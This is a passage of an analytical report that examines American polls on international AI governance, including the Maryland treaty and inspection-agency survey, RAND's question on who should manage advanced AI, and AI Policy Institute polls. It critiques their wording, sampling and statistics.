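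A question about joint testing would also have to name the partner country or leave respondents to imagine one. Whether the partner is Britain or China could matter a great deal. Americans have become friendlier to China in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in a survey of 10–21 July 2026, 57% favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% favoured limiting its power. But 63% of the Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement preferred to limit Chinese power. The survey question was not about AI. On AI, the poll by America's New Majority Project found that most Americans doubt China would keep to an agreement.

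Joint testing could also reveal sensitive information to other countries. AI Policy Institute (2026) toplines from June 2026 describe an arrangement "to let government experts test the most advanced AI models before release". The experts would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and other dangerous uses. Voters may approve of their own government finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but strongly oppose sharing the answer with other governments. A foreign tester might also learn a good deal about how an American model works, and 79% in the Gallup survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

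Governments that already cooperate have the same concern. In one paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency about evaluations as possible, but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking. A survey question that explained such limits might get more support than one that only mentioned foreign governments testing American models.

Pollsters have occasionally included international cooperation in a question on testing, but only as one part of a broader proposal. A January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute (2025) found that 56% of respondents supported authorising the US AI Safety Institute through legislation, while 12% were against and 32% were unsure. The next question described a bill that would do this and also promote "international collaboration on AI standards and research", set up testing facilities at government laboratories,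 run prize competitions and release datasets to researchers. A respondent could support the bill for any of those reasons, so comparing the two questions would not isolate the appeal of working with other countries. Collaboration on standards is also very different from officials of two countries testing a model together.

Even the phrase "joint testing" could mislead respondents. It covers both the British and American tests of particular models in 2024 and the network's exercises, which were mostly about methods. Some respondents might think of tests between companies rather than tests by governments. *AISN #82* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

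Joint testing could be more popular than testing by one government. The 47% of Americans who don't trust their own country to regulate AI might welcome a second government as a check on their own. People who prefer independent experts might also see foreign testers as less beholden to American companies. Others would object to any foreign access, and existing surveys don't show which group is larger.

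## An inspection agency put to American voters with arguments on both sides

In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation described to American voters a treaty and an agency with powers of inspection, presented an argument on each side, and then asked for their decision. Of those voters, 77% supported the plan, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. By comparison, ControlAI's 2023 poll found 78% support in Britain for a global watchdog, but ControlAI published no details of what the watchdog could do.

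### The policymaking simulation

The programme calls its method a policymaking simulation, because respondents go through a short version of what a legislator does before a vote. According to Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers wrote a briefing and arguments for each proposal, and experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text. The aim was to make the briefing accurate and balanced and to present the strongest arguments each side was making. The researchers revised the text in response and tested whether someone with a high-school education could follow it.

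Respondents then took the proposals one at a time:

1. They read a briefing on the problem and the proposed policy.
2. They read arguments for and against the policy, and rated each as very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing.
3. They scored the policy from 0 to 10, where 0 meant "not at all acceptable", 5 "just tolerable" and 10 "very acceptable".
4. They made a final recommendation, to favour the policy or oppose it.

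Having to rate the arguments makes it harder for respondents to skip the objections. The 0–10 score helps separate people who like a policy from people who would only tolerate it, which a favour-or-oppose question can't do.

The survey ran online from 16 to 23 February 2024. Precision Sample supplied 3,610 registered voters from opt-in panels with more than nine million members in total. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, education, income, race, region and party. They put the agency proposal to a random two-thirds of the sample, or about 2,400 people. For 77% support in a group that size, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points before accounting for weighting.

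Kull and his co-authors name no outside funder for the AI survey. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus credit the Democracy Fund and the Hewlett, Rockefeller Brothers, MacArthur and Circle foundations with supporting an earlier study of agreement between the parties. The programme works with Voice of the People, a nonpartisan organisation that wants citizens to have more influence on government. Neither group's stated mission is about AI, but both argue that consulting the public can reveal common ground between Republicans and Democrats, and a result like this one supports that argument.

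### The treaty, the agency and the two arguments

Respondents had answered about 40 questions before they were asked about the agency. They had read that AI could lead to new medicines, earlier detection of tumours and trillions of dollars of growth. They had also read about deepfakes, biased lending software and a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people. Half of those asked about the agency had just finished a similar exercise on banning autonomous weapons. The published results combine the two halves, so readers can't tell whether the weapons questions affected the answers.

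The briefing on the agency, printed in full in the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), began with some experts' fear that large, highly autonomous AI programs could escape human control and cause massive harm. One sentence gave other experts' view that this is unrealistic and that no evidence supports it. Respondents then read that more than half of the AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. That figure came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey. The briefing ended with the risk that people could hack or misuse powerful AI.

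The proposed treaty had two parts. In the first, member countries would agree on rules for large-scale AI programs. The rules would aim to ensure that:

- human operators can always shut a program down
- it has strong protection against hacking and misuse
- it does not cause major unintended harm.

Members could add rules as the technology changed. The second part was an international agency that would monitor and inspect large-scale AI projects and help fix problems. Member countries would have to disclose information about their projects and accept inspections, and countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to do the same.

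The Program for Public Consultation compared the agency to the IAEA in its press release, but respondents did not see that comparison. They read that the plan followed earlier treaties on dangerous technologies "such as nuclear and biochemical weapons". This is more alarming than a comparison to the IAEA, because much of the IAEA's work concerns civilian power and medicine.

The argument in favour was that an AI problem in one country could easily become a problem for every country. Hackers could use AI to bring down power grids, deepfakes could disrupt elections and markets, and a powerful program might decide that people threatened its survival. No country could prevent all this alone. The argument against was that AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon, because private businesses build most of it and can do so almost anywhere. A global agency would gain sweeping authority to enter those businesses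 and inspect their property, which would violate national sovereignty and lead to abuse.

| Share who found the argument convincing | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: countries cannot prevent these harms alone | 85% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Against: the agency would have too much power | 58% | 62% | 54% | 61% |

More voters also found the argument in favour "very convincing" (48%, compared with 22% for the argument against). At least 43% must have found both arguments convincing, since 85% found the argument in favour convincing and 58% found the argument against convincing. By the same arithmetic, at least 34% found the argument against convincing but still favoured the plan, which is more than half of those whom that argument convinced.

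These overlaps are good evidence that the plan's support did not depend on people overlooking the objection. They may also mean that "somewhat convincing" is a low bar. Acquiescence can affect ratings of arguments as well as policies, and a respondent who agrees with each reasonable-sounding paragraph would produce the same overlap.

### What the 77% agreed to

Support was broad across parties and most kinds of congressional district. It was 71% among both Republicans and independents. It was 70% in the most Republican districts and 79% in the most Democratic ones, but highest, at 80%, in districts that leaned slightly Republican.

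The acceptability scores showed weaker support than the final vote. Two-thirds of respondents (67%) scored the plan at 6 or higher, 17% gave it 5, and 16% scored it lower. At least a tenth of all respondents therefore favoured a plan they had rated as just tolerable or worse, and at least 7% opposed a plan they had rated as tolerable or better.

The final question also offered no "not sure" option, and only 0.5% of respondents gave neither answer. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 question on banning smarter-than-human AI by treaty, support was 49% overall but 71% among people who took a side. Much of the gap between that 49% and the 77% here therefore comes from how the two polls handled undecided people, rather than from the briefing or the milder proposal.

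The wording has a more awkward problem. Just before the 0–10 score, the programme restated the proposal in one sentence that mentioned a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs" but not the agency. The final question also omitted the agency, asking about the United States "actively working with other nations" on such a treaty. Kull and his co-authors nonetheless describe the result as support for an international organisation "with intrusive powers".

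That description is defensible, because respondents had just read about the inspections and the argument against was almost entirely about them, so many must have had the agency in mind. But a voter who liked the shared rules and disliked the inspectors could reasonably have chosen "favor", and the survey can't show how many did. The question was also about working towards a treaty, which commits the country to less than joining one, since a senator could support the negotiations and still vote against the resulting treaty.

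The sentence restating the proposal was oddly in the present tense, as if the United States were already negotiating. No such treaty existed even in draft, according to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey. Anyone who took the sentence literally would have thought they were approving current policy, which some people find easier than calling for a new one.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025

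The same survey included a proposed treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. Under the treaty, a weapon could use AI to find a target and lock on to it, but a person would have to decide whether to shoot. Member countries would disclose how they use AI in weapons, and a UN agency would inspect the weapons. The programme put this proposal to two-thirds of the sample as well, and 81% were in favour.

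Respondents saw arguments for and against the treaty. Supporters argued that weapons outside human control are far too risky, and that nobody can know how they will behave in battle until armies use them. Opponents argued that AI weapons could be more accurate than soldiers, that countries that refused to sign or cheated would gain an advantage, and that existing law already bans weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately.

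The programme asked about the weapons treaty again from 30 July to 7 August 2025, giving 1,202 adults the same proposal and arguments, and 74% supported the treaty. The full results are in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Answer | February 2024, registered voters | July–August 2025, all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the treaty | 81% | 74% |
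| Republicans in favour | 77% | 75% |
| Democrats in favour | 85% | 77% |
| Independents in favour | 78% | 63% |
| Scored it 6 to 10 | 68% | 66% |
| Scored it 5 | 16% | 18% |
| Scored it 0 to 4 | 15% | 16% |
| Found "too risky" convincing | 89% | 81% |
| Found "cheats would gain" convincing | 54% | 60% |
| Had heard "a lot" or "some" about recent AI developments | 75% | 69% |

The 7-point fall is larger than chance would explain, since the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points before weighting. But changes in method may account for some of it. The first survey covered registered voters, while the second covered all adults, who on average follow politics less closely. Different companies supplied the respondents, and in 2025 the researchers also weighted by home ownership and marital status. They also describe stricter checks on respondents, including a question that caught people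 who claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

The last row of the table suggests that these changes mattered. AI was about as prominent in the news in mid-2025 as in early 2024, yet the share of people who had heard at least "some" about it fell by 6 points overall, and from 74% to 53% among independents. The most likely explanation is that the second survey reached less attentive people. Support for the treaty also fell most among independents.

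The acceptability scores are a further reason for caution. They barely moved, and the share of people who found the treaty less than tolerable rose by only about one percentage point. If Americans had turned against the treaty, the scores should have dropped along with the final vote. The change was mainly in how people with similar scores voted at the end.

Some of the fall may still be real. Support for government tests of software that makes important decisions about people hardly changed between the same two samples (81% and 79%), so the new sample did not lower support for everything. The 2025 respondents also found both arguments against the weapons treaty more convincing than the 2024 respondents did, and both arguments for it less convincing. These results are consistent with a modest fall in support for the treaty, but the two surveys sampled different populations, so they cannot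 measure it.

Respondents did not learn in either year that their own government opposed a ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that more than 100 countries supported one, while the United States, Britain, Russia and several other military powers did not. Yet the sentence restating this proposal described the United States as already working on the treaty.

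### The agency question after 2024

The programme did not repeat the agency question the following year, so there is no 2025 figure to compare with the 77%. The weapons treaty was the only international proposal in the 2025 survey, and the fall in support for it does not show that support for the agency fell too. A voter could easily become less supportive of a weapons ban for military reasons and still feel the same about inspecting AI companies.

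Pollsters again asked about a proposed treaty on large-scale AI in July 2026, in surveys conducted nationally and in competitive states and congressional districts before the midterm elections. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports large majorities in both parties for such a treaty and for the weapons ban. In nearly all of the competitive states and districts, at least two-thirds of both Republicans and Democrats supported every AI proposal in the survey.

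That is useful evidence that the support did not disappear in two years, but weaker evidence that AI is an unusual area of agreement. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that the programme picked the policies for the series because earlier surveys had consistently found majorities of both parties behind them. It also reports that by late October the programme had counted 106 policies with majority support in both parties nationally. With so many policies passing, either the parties' voters agree far more than their politicians do, as the programme believes, or the method makes it fairly easy for a proposal to pass, or both.

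### The case for briefing respondents, and its limits

The Program for Public Consultation argues in *What is Public Consultation?* that standard polls work well on issues people have already thought about, but that on other issues pollsters can get meaningful answers only if they first supply information and arguments. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the programme's partner, Voice of the People, compares the process to a trial, in which jurors who know little about a case at first hear both sides before they decide.

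The defence is persuasive here, since few Americans are likely to have had a settled view on international AI inspections in early 2024. Respondents to the Maryland survey knew that inspectors would examine private companies' work. They also read the objection last, just before deciding, so the order of the arguments gave the plan no obvious advantage. The White House has since made a similar objection to global governance of AI.

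The Program for Public Consultation goes further and claims that support measured in this way is "resilient and not likely to fade when voters hear a counter argument". Its evidence on the agency is too weak for that claim. Respondents read only one argument against the agency, and it did not mention that other countries might cheat or that the United States might lose its lead in AI. The Program evidently knew that cheating was a concern, because it included that argument against the weapons treaty, and a majority found it convincing. Leaving it out for the agency was a serious omission, because the poll by America's New Majority Project found that most Americans worry that China might cheat.

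The trial comparison also falls short because each side in a trial can challenge the other's evidence. In the survey, the figure on human extinction and the comparison with nuclear treaties appeared in the briefing, which respondents had reason to treat as neutral fact. The argument against did dispute the nuclear comparison, but nobody disputed the extinction figure or explained how the experts had arrived at it, though the briefing did include one sentence on the sceptics' view. Leaving the risk out would also have been misleading, since fear of losing control of AI is the main reason anyone has proposed such an agency. But respondents got several sentences on what could go wrong with AI and very little on what could go wrong with the treaty.

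Respondents in effect judged a treaty that would work as designed. Its rules aimed to ensure that people could *always* shut down a large AI program, which hardly anyone would oppose, but the briefing did not explain whether engineers or inspectors could guarantee this. It also did not say what the treaty would cost or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. The treaties the briefing cited have a mixed record. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and then tested a bomb. Mentioning those cases alongside the successes might have lowered support, though it might also have persuaded some people that inspections need to be stricter.

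Expert review is meant to catch such problems, but it does not satisfy every opponent. The Institute for Free Speech, a critic of campaign-finance regulation, complained that an earlier Maryland survey on the issue relied on questions that were "either excessively subjective or dubious".

Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, argues that any poll that informs people before asking their opinion measures hypothetical opinion rather than existing opinion. He cites a 2010 poll that summarised the case for and against full-body scanners at airports and found 64% in support and 32% opposed. Moore writes that the result might, at best, predict what the public would think if everyone heard the arguments in exactly the same way, and that another pollster could introduce the issue differently and get a contradictory result.

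The programme could accept most of this, since its stated aim is to learn what people would recommend after a fair hearing. The disagreement is then mainly about how to report the result. It is accurate to say that 77% of voters favoured working towards a treaty after reading a briefing and two arguments. The press release announced that a large majority "favors the creation of such an international agency", which presents a conditional result as a description of American opinion.

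Moore also criticises pollsters for ignoring how strongly people hold their views. The Maryland survey does better on this than most others on AI treaties because it used a 0–10 scale, but it does not show whether the views last. To test that, the programme would need to question the same people again some weeks later, after they had heard different arguments from other sources. Every respondent in the 2024 survey read the briefing first, so the results cannot show whether it raised or lowered support for the agency. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that answered without a briefing.

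## Who Americans would trust to run advanced AI: RAND's 2025 survey

Voters in the Maryland survey judged only one plan for an international agency. In spring 2025, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, asked Americans to pick one manager for advanced AI from a list. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

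Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, conclude that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI, even though most also want the United States to lead the field. Their data better support the weaker conclusion that a multinational arrangement appeals to a good number of the people who have a view. The survey doesn't show that these people prefer it to American control, or that they were thinking about oversight when they answered.

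### How RAND recruits its panel

The 2,000 respondents answered online in March and April 2025. They belonged to RAND's American Life Panel, a probability panel, which means that RAND picks addresses at random from a list of all US addresses and lets one adult from each household join, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Members earn $10 to $20 per survey. People join opt-in panels, by contrast, through the company's website, often after seeing an offer of money or fun, according to AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' association.

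An opt-in online panel misses people who never go online, who are likely to know less about AI and may well trust different institutions. RAND's sample can include these people because it gives computers and internet access to panel members who could not otherwise take part (RAND, *American Life Panel (ALP)*).

Random invitations do not guarantee a representative sample, because people can ignore them. *Racial differences in institutional trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and refusal* reports that 2,080 of the 3,391 members invited to a 2021 survey on the same panel took part, or 61%. That figure leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel. Sargent and his co-authors give no response rate for the AI survey. Some panel members were also not randomly selected. *The RAND American Life Panel* (Pollard and Baird, 2017) lists some earlier groups that joined through referrals from other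 respondents or through relatives.

RAND weighted the answers to Census Bureau figures for age, race and education within each gender, and for family income by household size. It did not weight by party or past vote, which YouGov often does. This could matter because Gallup found the same spring that Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to want to develop AI with a broad coalition of countries. If the sample leaned Democratic, the multinational option would look more popular than it is.

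RAND funded the survey with income from its Technology and Security Policy Center and gifts from donors. It doesn't campaign for an AI treaty, so there is less reason to suspect a sponsor effect (the part of a result that comes from the sponsor's choices) than with ControlAI or the AI Policy Institute.

### One question with seven answers

Respondents first rated how important it is for "a responsible entity" to oversee AI systems that match or surpass people's abilities and to check that those systems are safe. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. Like the 2023 question on "careful management", this question is easy to agree with.

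They also rated the importance of American leadership in AI and how concerned they would be if China led. On each question 72% gave at least 6, and more than a third gave 10. The question about trust referred to AI systems of growing ability and asked:

"… who would you trust most to manage and operate them?"

Respondents could choose one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

- a foreign government
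- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above.

In their text, Sargent and colleagues describe the order of the answers instead of giving exact shares, but even the order sets some limits. Let *n* be the share who chose "none of the above". The two partnerships together had more than half of the remaining answers, which is more than (1 − *n*)/2. Neither partnership was more popular than "none of the above", so together they had at most 2*n*. Therefore

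2*n* > (1 − *n*)/2

and *n* must be more than 20%. At least a fifth of Americans, in other words, declined every arrangement on the list. The multinational option can't have had a majority of all respondents either, because "none of the above" had at least as many.

The claim that more than half of those with a preference chose a partnership also depends on counting multinational and public-private partnerships together. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with a preference, 27 might choose a multinational partnership, 26 a public-private partnership, 24 the US government, 20 private firms and 3 something else. Partnerships would then have 53 supporters. But a public-private partnership can be entirely American, and the three arrangements that need no other country would have 70. The published result is therefore compatible with a large majority for keeping AI under American control.

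RAND has drawn two rather different messages from the same respondents. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (October 2025) emphasised how closely the public's competitive attitude matched the Trump administration's, while the July 2026 paper emphasises cooperation. The data give some support to both, since a person can want the United States to be ahead and still want it to work with others.

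### What "none of the above" could mean

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. That is plausible, because the list had no "not sure" option and the people who chose "none of the above" seem less engaged in some respects. For example, they tended to rate American leadership in AI as less important. RAND's researchers also don't mention giving respondents a briefing or arguments, so people may have answered after only a few seconds' thought. RAND runs shared surveys of 2,000 adults each April and October, and advises in its *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* that each question should take no more than about 20 seconds. The AI survey was the same size and ran at about the same time of year, so it may have been part of one of these.

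People who distrusted everyone on the list would have given the same answer, and distrust was common in 2025. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew study from that April in which 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Pew's other survey, nearly half distrusted their own country to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts both companies and the government has little reason to like a partnership between them, and may expect the same government to represent the country in a multinational partnership.

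Other respondents may have answered "none of the above" because RAND's list left out the body they trusted. The question about monitoring had mentioned "a non-profit organization" as a possible overseer, but the list of managers did not include one. The list also left out universities and independent experts, although experts were the most popular testers in Gallup's survey. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) found that Americans most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, international scientific organisations were among the top choices to make decisions about AI development.

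The random order may have added some noise. If RAND shuffled all seven answers, about one respondent in seven saw "none of the above" first, where it makes no sense.

The paper's abstract omits the most common answer, "none of the above". It lists six arrangements and calls the two partnerships "the preferred forms of governance". Sargent and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences.

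### What predicted people's choices

To find out who chose what, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression. This method compares each arrangement with a reference answer, here "none of the above", and estimates how the odds of choosing one over the other change with a respondent's other answers and characteristics. For the multinational option, the equation is

ln(share choosing multinational ÷ share choosing none) = constant + 0.208 × monitoring + 0.162 × US leadership − 0.046 × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

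where ln is the natural logarithm. To turn a coefficient into a change in the odds, raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to its power. The coefficient for monitoring is 0.208, and *e* to the power 0.208 is about 1.23. So each extra point of importance that a person gave to monitoring goes with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", if everything else in the equation stays the same.

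The effect multiplies with each additional point. The odds of choosing the multinational option over "none of the above" are about 2.3 times as high for someone who rated monitoring at 10 as for someone who rated it at 6. If the people who gave 6 and chose one of those two answers split evenly between them, about 70% of similar people who gave 10 would pick the multinational option.

The table converts the coefficients for the four main arrangements. A figure above 1 means respondents become more likely to choose that arrangement over "none of the above" with each extra point.

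| Change in odds for each extra point | Importance of monitoring | Importance of US leadership | Concern about China leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96 (could be chance) |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02 (could be chance) | 1.28 | 1.04 (could be chance) |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

Sargent and colleagues report that people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. They take this as a sign that the public sees multinational partnerships as well suited to robust governance. However, their discussion of the result doesn't mention that these people were also more likely to choose the US government. Support for a public-private partnership barely varied with concern about monitoring, which is another reason not to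 count the two kinds of partnership together.

Concern about China predicted choosing the US government or private firms, but had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Subtracting one coefficient from the other allows a direct comparison between the multinational option and the US government. In that comparison, four extra points on monitoring multiply the odds of choosing the multinational option by about 1.5, while four extra points of concern about China multiply the odds of choosing the US government by about 2.1. A person who scored four points higher on both would therefore lean slightly more towards the US government. These are rough estimates, because the paper does not test the differences between arrangements, but they suggest that worry about China could outweigh the wish for monitoring when people have to choose who runs AI.

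RAND's earlier report helps explain that worry. People more familiar with AI tended to care more about American leadership but were no more or less concerned about China leading. RAND infers that the concern comes from general views of China rather than fears about AI. If so, learning more about AI may do little to change it.

The regression left out political party, which could explain some of the link between valuing monitoring and favouring the multinational option. Democrats may both value monitoring more and like international cooperation more. If so, persuading a Republican that monitoring matters would not necessarily make them favour a multinational partnership. RAND also surveyed people only once, so the data can't show which opinion came first.

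Income and sex also made a large difference. Compared with people in households earning less than $25,000, those in households earning $50,000 or more had over twice the odds of choosing either kind of partnership over "none of the above". Men had about 1.4 times women's odds of choosing the multinational option and 2.6 times their odds of choosing the public-private one. Partnerships may therefore appeal less to poorer people and women than the overall result suggests, although these groups may also have thought least about the question.

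### Running AI and inspecting it

Sargent and colleagues asked who should "manage and operate" AI because they thought the public would find this easier to answer than an abstract question about governance. They then interpret the answers as views on oversight, but people often want different organisations to operate a technology and to inspect it. A power company runs a nuclear plant, for example, while the IAEA only sends inspectors. An American could trust private firms most to run AI because they have the engineers, and for that reason want an international agency to check their work.

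The multinational option is closer to a shared laboratory, in which several countries build and run AI together, than to the agency in the Maryland survey. The wording printed in the paper doesn't specify whether the partners are governments or companies, or whether they include China. "Multinational" is also a common word for a large company, so some respondents may have pictured a group of corporations.

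For these reasons the RAND result is consistent with the Maryland survey, in which 77% of voters backed a treaty and an agency. RAND's respondents could choose only one option, so someone who chose the US government could have a multinational partnership as a close second choice, and could also approve of an inspection agency. When Gallup let people name more than one body to write the rules for AI, 54% named the US government and a similar share named companies working together, according to Vigers and Lall.

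The survey does cast doubt on the idea that people who approve of an international agency would make it their first choice. Several competing proposals can each win majority approval, so a senator deciding between an American regulator and an international one would need to know which one voters prefer, and by how much.

Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for the AI policy nonprofit Fathom from 29 January to 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that, when asked to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) and 41% preferred full US control. That lead is larger than chance would usually produce in a random sample of that size, but far smaller than the margin in the Maryland survey,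 even though "coordination" requires less of a country than opening its companies to inspectors.

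## The AI Policy Institute's polls of 2024 and 2026

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose 2023 question about a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI drew 49% support, now relies mostly on forced-choice questions like Fathom's. In its June 2026 poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. In the same poll, 55% of likely voters wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared standards, which is a milder idea than a treaty and need not involve China.

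### Who AIPI is and whom it polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that wants governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and it uses polls to make the case. When it announced its first poll in 2023, it said its core mission was to demonstrate that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI". It also wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. Those two aims can conflict, because a pollster who wants to shape opinion has a reason to choose questions that bring out concern. AIPI also has a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, that campaigns for legislation, according to AIPI's *New Polling* (2026).

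In AIPI's favour, it has published full toplines for many of its polls, and its questions often include an argument on each side.

YouGov fielded AIPI's first polls. AIPI now runs its own surveys on opt-in panels. In June 2026 it reached those panels through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey respondents. It weights the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. People who fail attention checks stay in the sample, but their answers get less weight.

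All this weighting increases the margin of error. The June 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, but AIPI reports 4.2, the margin for a random sample of about 540. In early June 2024 AIPI polled more people, 1,481, but reported a larger margin of 5 points, equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 400.

AIPI cites a 2023 exercise as evidence that its panels are sound. YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions with the same wording and got similar results. This is mildly reassuring, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so both samples could be biased in the same direction.

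### Using an American lead to stop everyone

In late June 2024 AIPI polled 1,040 Americans, with a reported margin of error of 3.4 points, and gave the results exclusively to TIME. One question offered two uses for America's lead in AI. TIME paraphrased most of the wording:

- The United States should use its lead to stop "any country" from developing powerful AI, and should do so through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" (50%).
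- The United States should build powerful AI as fast as possible, to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage over it (23%).

The other 27% chose neither.

The first option has the same goal as a treaty banning superintelligence, but the United States would pursue it from a position of strength and without anyone else's consent, whereas a treaty requires every country involved to agree to give something up. A voter who distrusts treaties could choose this option because it leaves Washington in charge, and so could a voter who would much prefer a treaty but saw only an arms race as the alternative. The 50% includes both groups, so it can't serve as an estimate of support for a treaty.

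The option is also ambiguous about the United States. "Any country" should include it, but some respondents may have pictured America policing others while its own companies carried on. The testing requirements also sound much milder than the worldwide halt they are meant to achieve. Such requirements were popular on their own in earlier polls, so some respondents may have been endorsing them rather than the halt.

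Another question in the poll had a similar problem. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose.

### Shared standards with other countries

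AIPI asked about cooperation more directly in its poll of 10–11 June 2026. It described a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on safety standards for the most advanced AI, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". Respondents then read two arguments, both given in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).

Supporters argued that cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control cross borders. They said coordinating with allies would make standards more effective and keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Opponents argued that international agreements could constrain American AI development, give foreign governments influence over US companies, and slow progress while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

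The final question was whether respondents supported or opposed the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI".

| | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Democrats | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Republicans | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Independents | 60% | 16% | 24% |

AIPI's report on the poll labels this item "Coordinate with allies on standards", but only the supporters' argument mentions allies. The proposal and the final question both refer to "other countries". The label is therefore narrower than what respondents approved, although most of them probably thought of allies after reading the arguments.

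AIPI counts the measure among those more popular with Democrats, but the 6-point gap between Democrats and Republicans may be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on the difference between them is more than 7 points before weighting, and about 10 if weighting reduces precision as much here as in the full sample. The clearer difference is in opposition, which was twice as high among Republicans as among independents.

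Support for cooperation was 22 points lower than support for the treaty and inspection agency in the Maryland survey, and lower than support for every domestic safety measure in the same AIPI poll. But Maryland's respondents had no "not sure" option. Among AIPI's respondents who took a side, 68% were in favour, which accounts for more than half of the gap with Maryland. The arguments respondents read could explain much of the rest, because Maryland's case against the agency never mentioned China. AIPI's result is good evidence that a modest majority of voters support cooperation even after reading that China might race ahead.

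The 55% support for shared standards with friendly countries is poor evidence about support for a treaty that includes rivals. The opponents' argument was that China would go on without restrictions. A treaty that bound China would answer that argument, and some of the 26% might then change their minds. But some supporters would drop out because they would not believe China's promises. In the America's New Majority Project (2024) survey of 2,000 registered voters, taken from 11 to 14 May that year, only 4% had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. These polls don't show which group is larger, so support for a treaty with China could be higher or lower than 55%.

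The result also depends on what voters think the alternative is. Fox News (2026) asked voters on 15–18 May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence, a far wider party gap than AIPI found a month later. A Republican can support shared standards and still prefer that the United States act alone if made to choose.

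The purpose of the cooperation probably matters too. In another AIPI poll, 63% supported and 14% opposed the MATCH Act, a bill to make allied nations match American export controls, according to *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. The bill also involves coordination with allies, but the United States sets the terms and the restrictions fall on someone else.

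### A ban that wins and loses

Three questions in the June 2026 poll paired off the same three policies:

- **No regulation.** Companies that make AI systems face no new rules, and users carry all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **A ban.** Building AI "more powerful than those currently in existence" becomes illegal "for the time being", until research proves that such systems would be safe.
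- **Standards.** Companies must add safety measures and security standards to their most advanced models, with guardrails that stop the AI from being used to create bioweapons or escaping human control.

AIPI had asked nearly the same questions of 1,228 people on 19–21 January 2025, as the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) records.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% (34% not sure) | 63% to 17% (19% not sure) |
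| Ban or standards | 20% to 58% (22% not sure) | 21% to 66% (13% not sure) |
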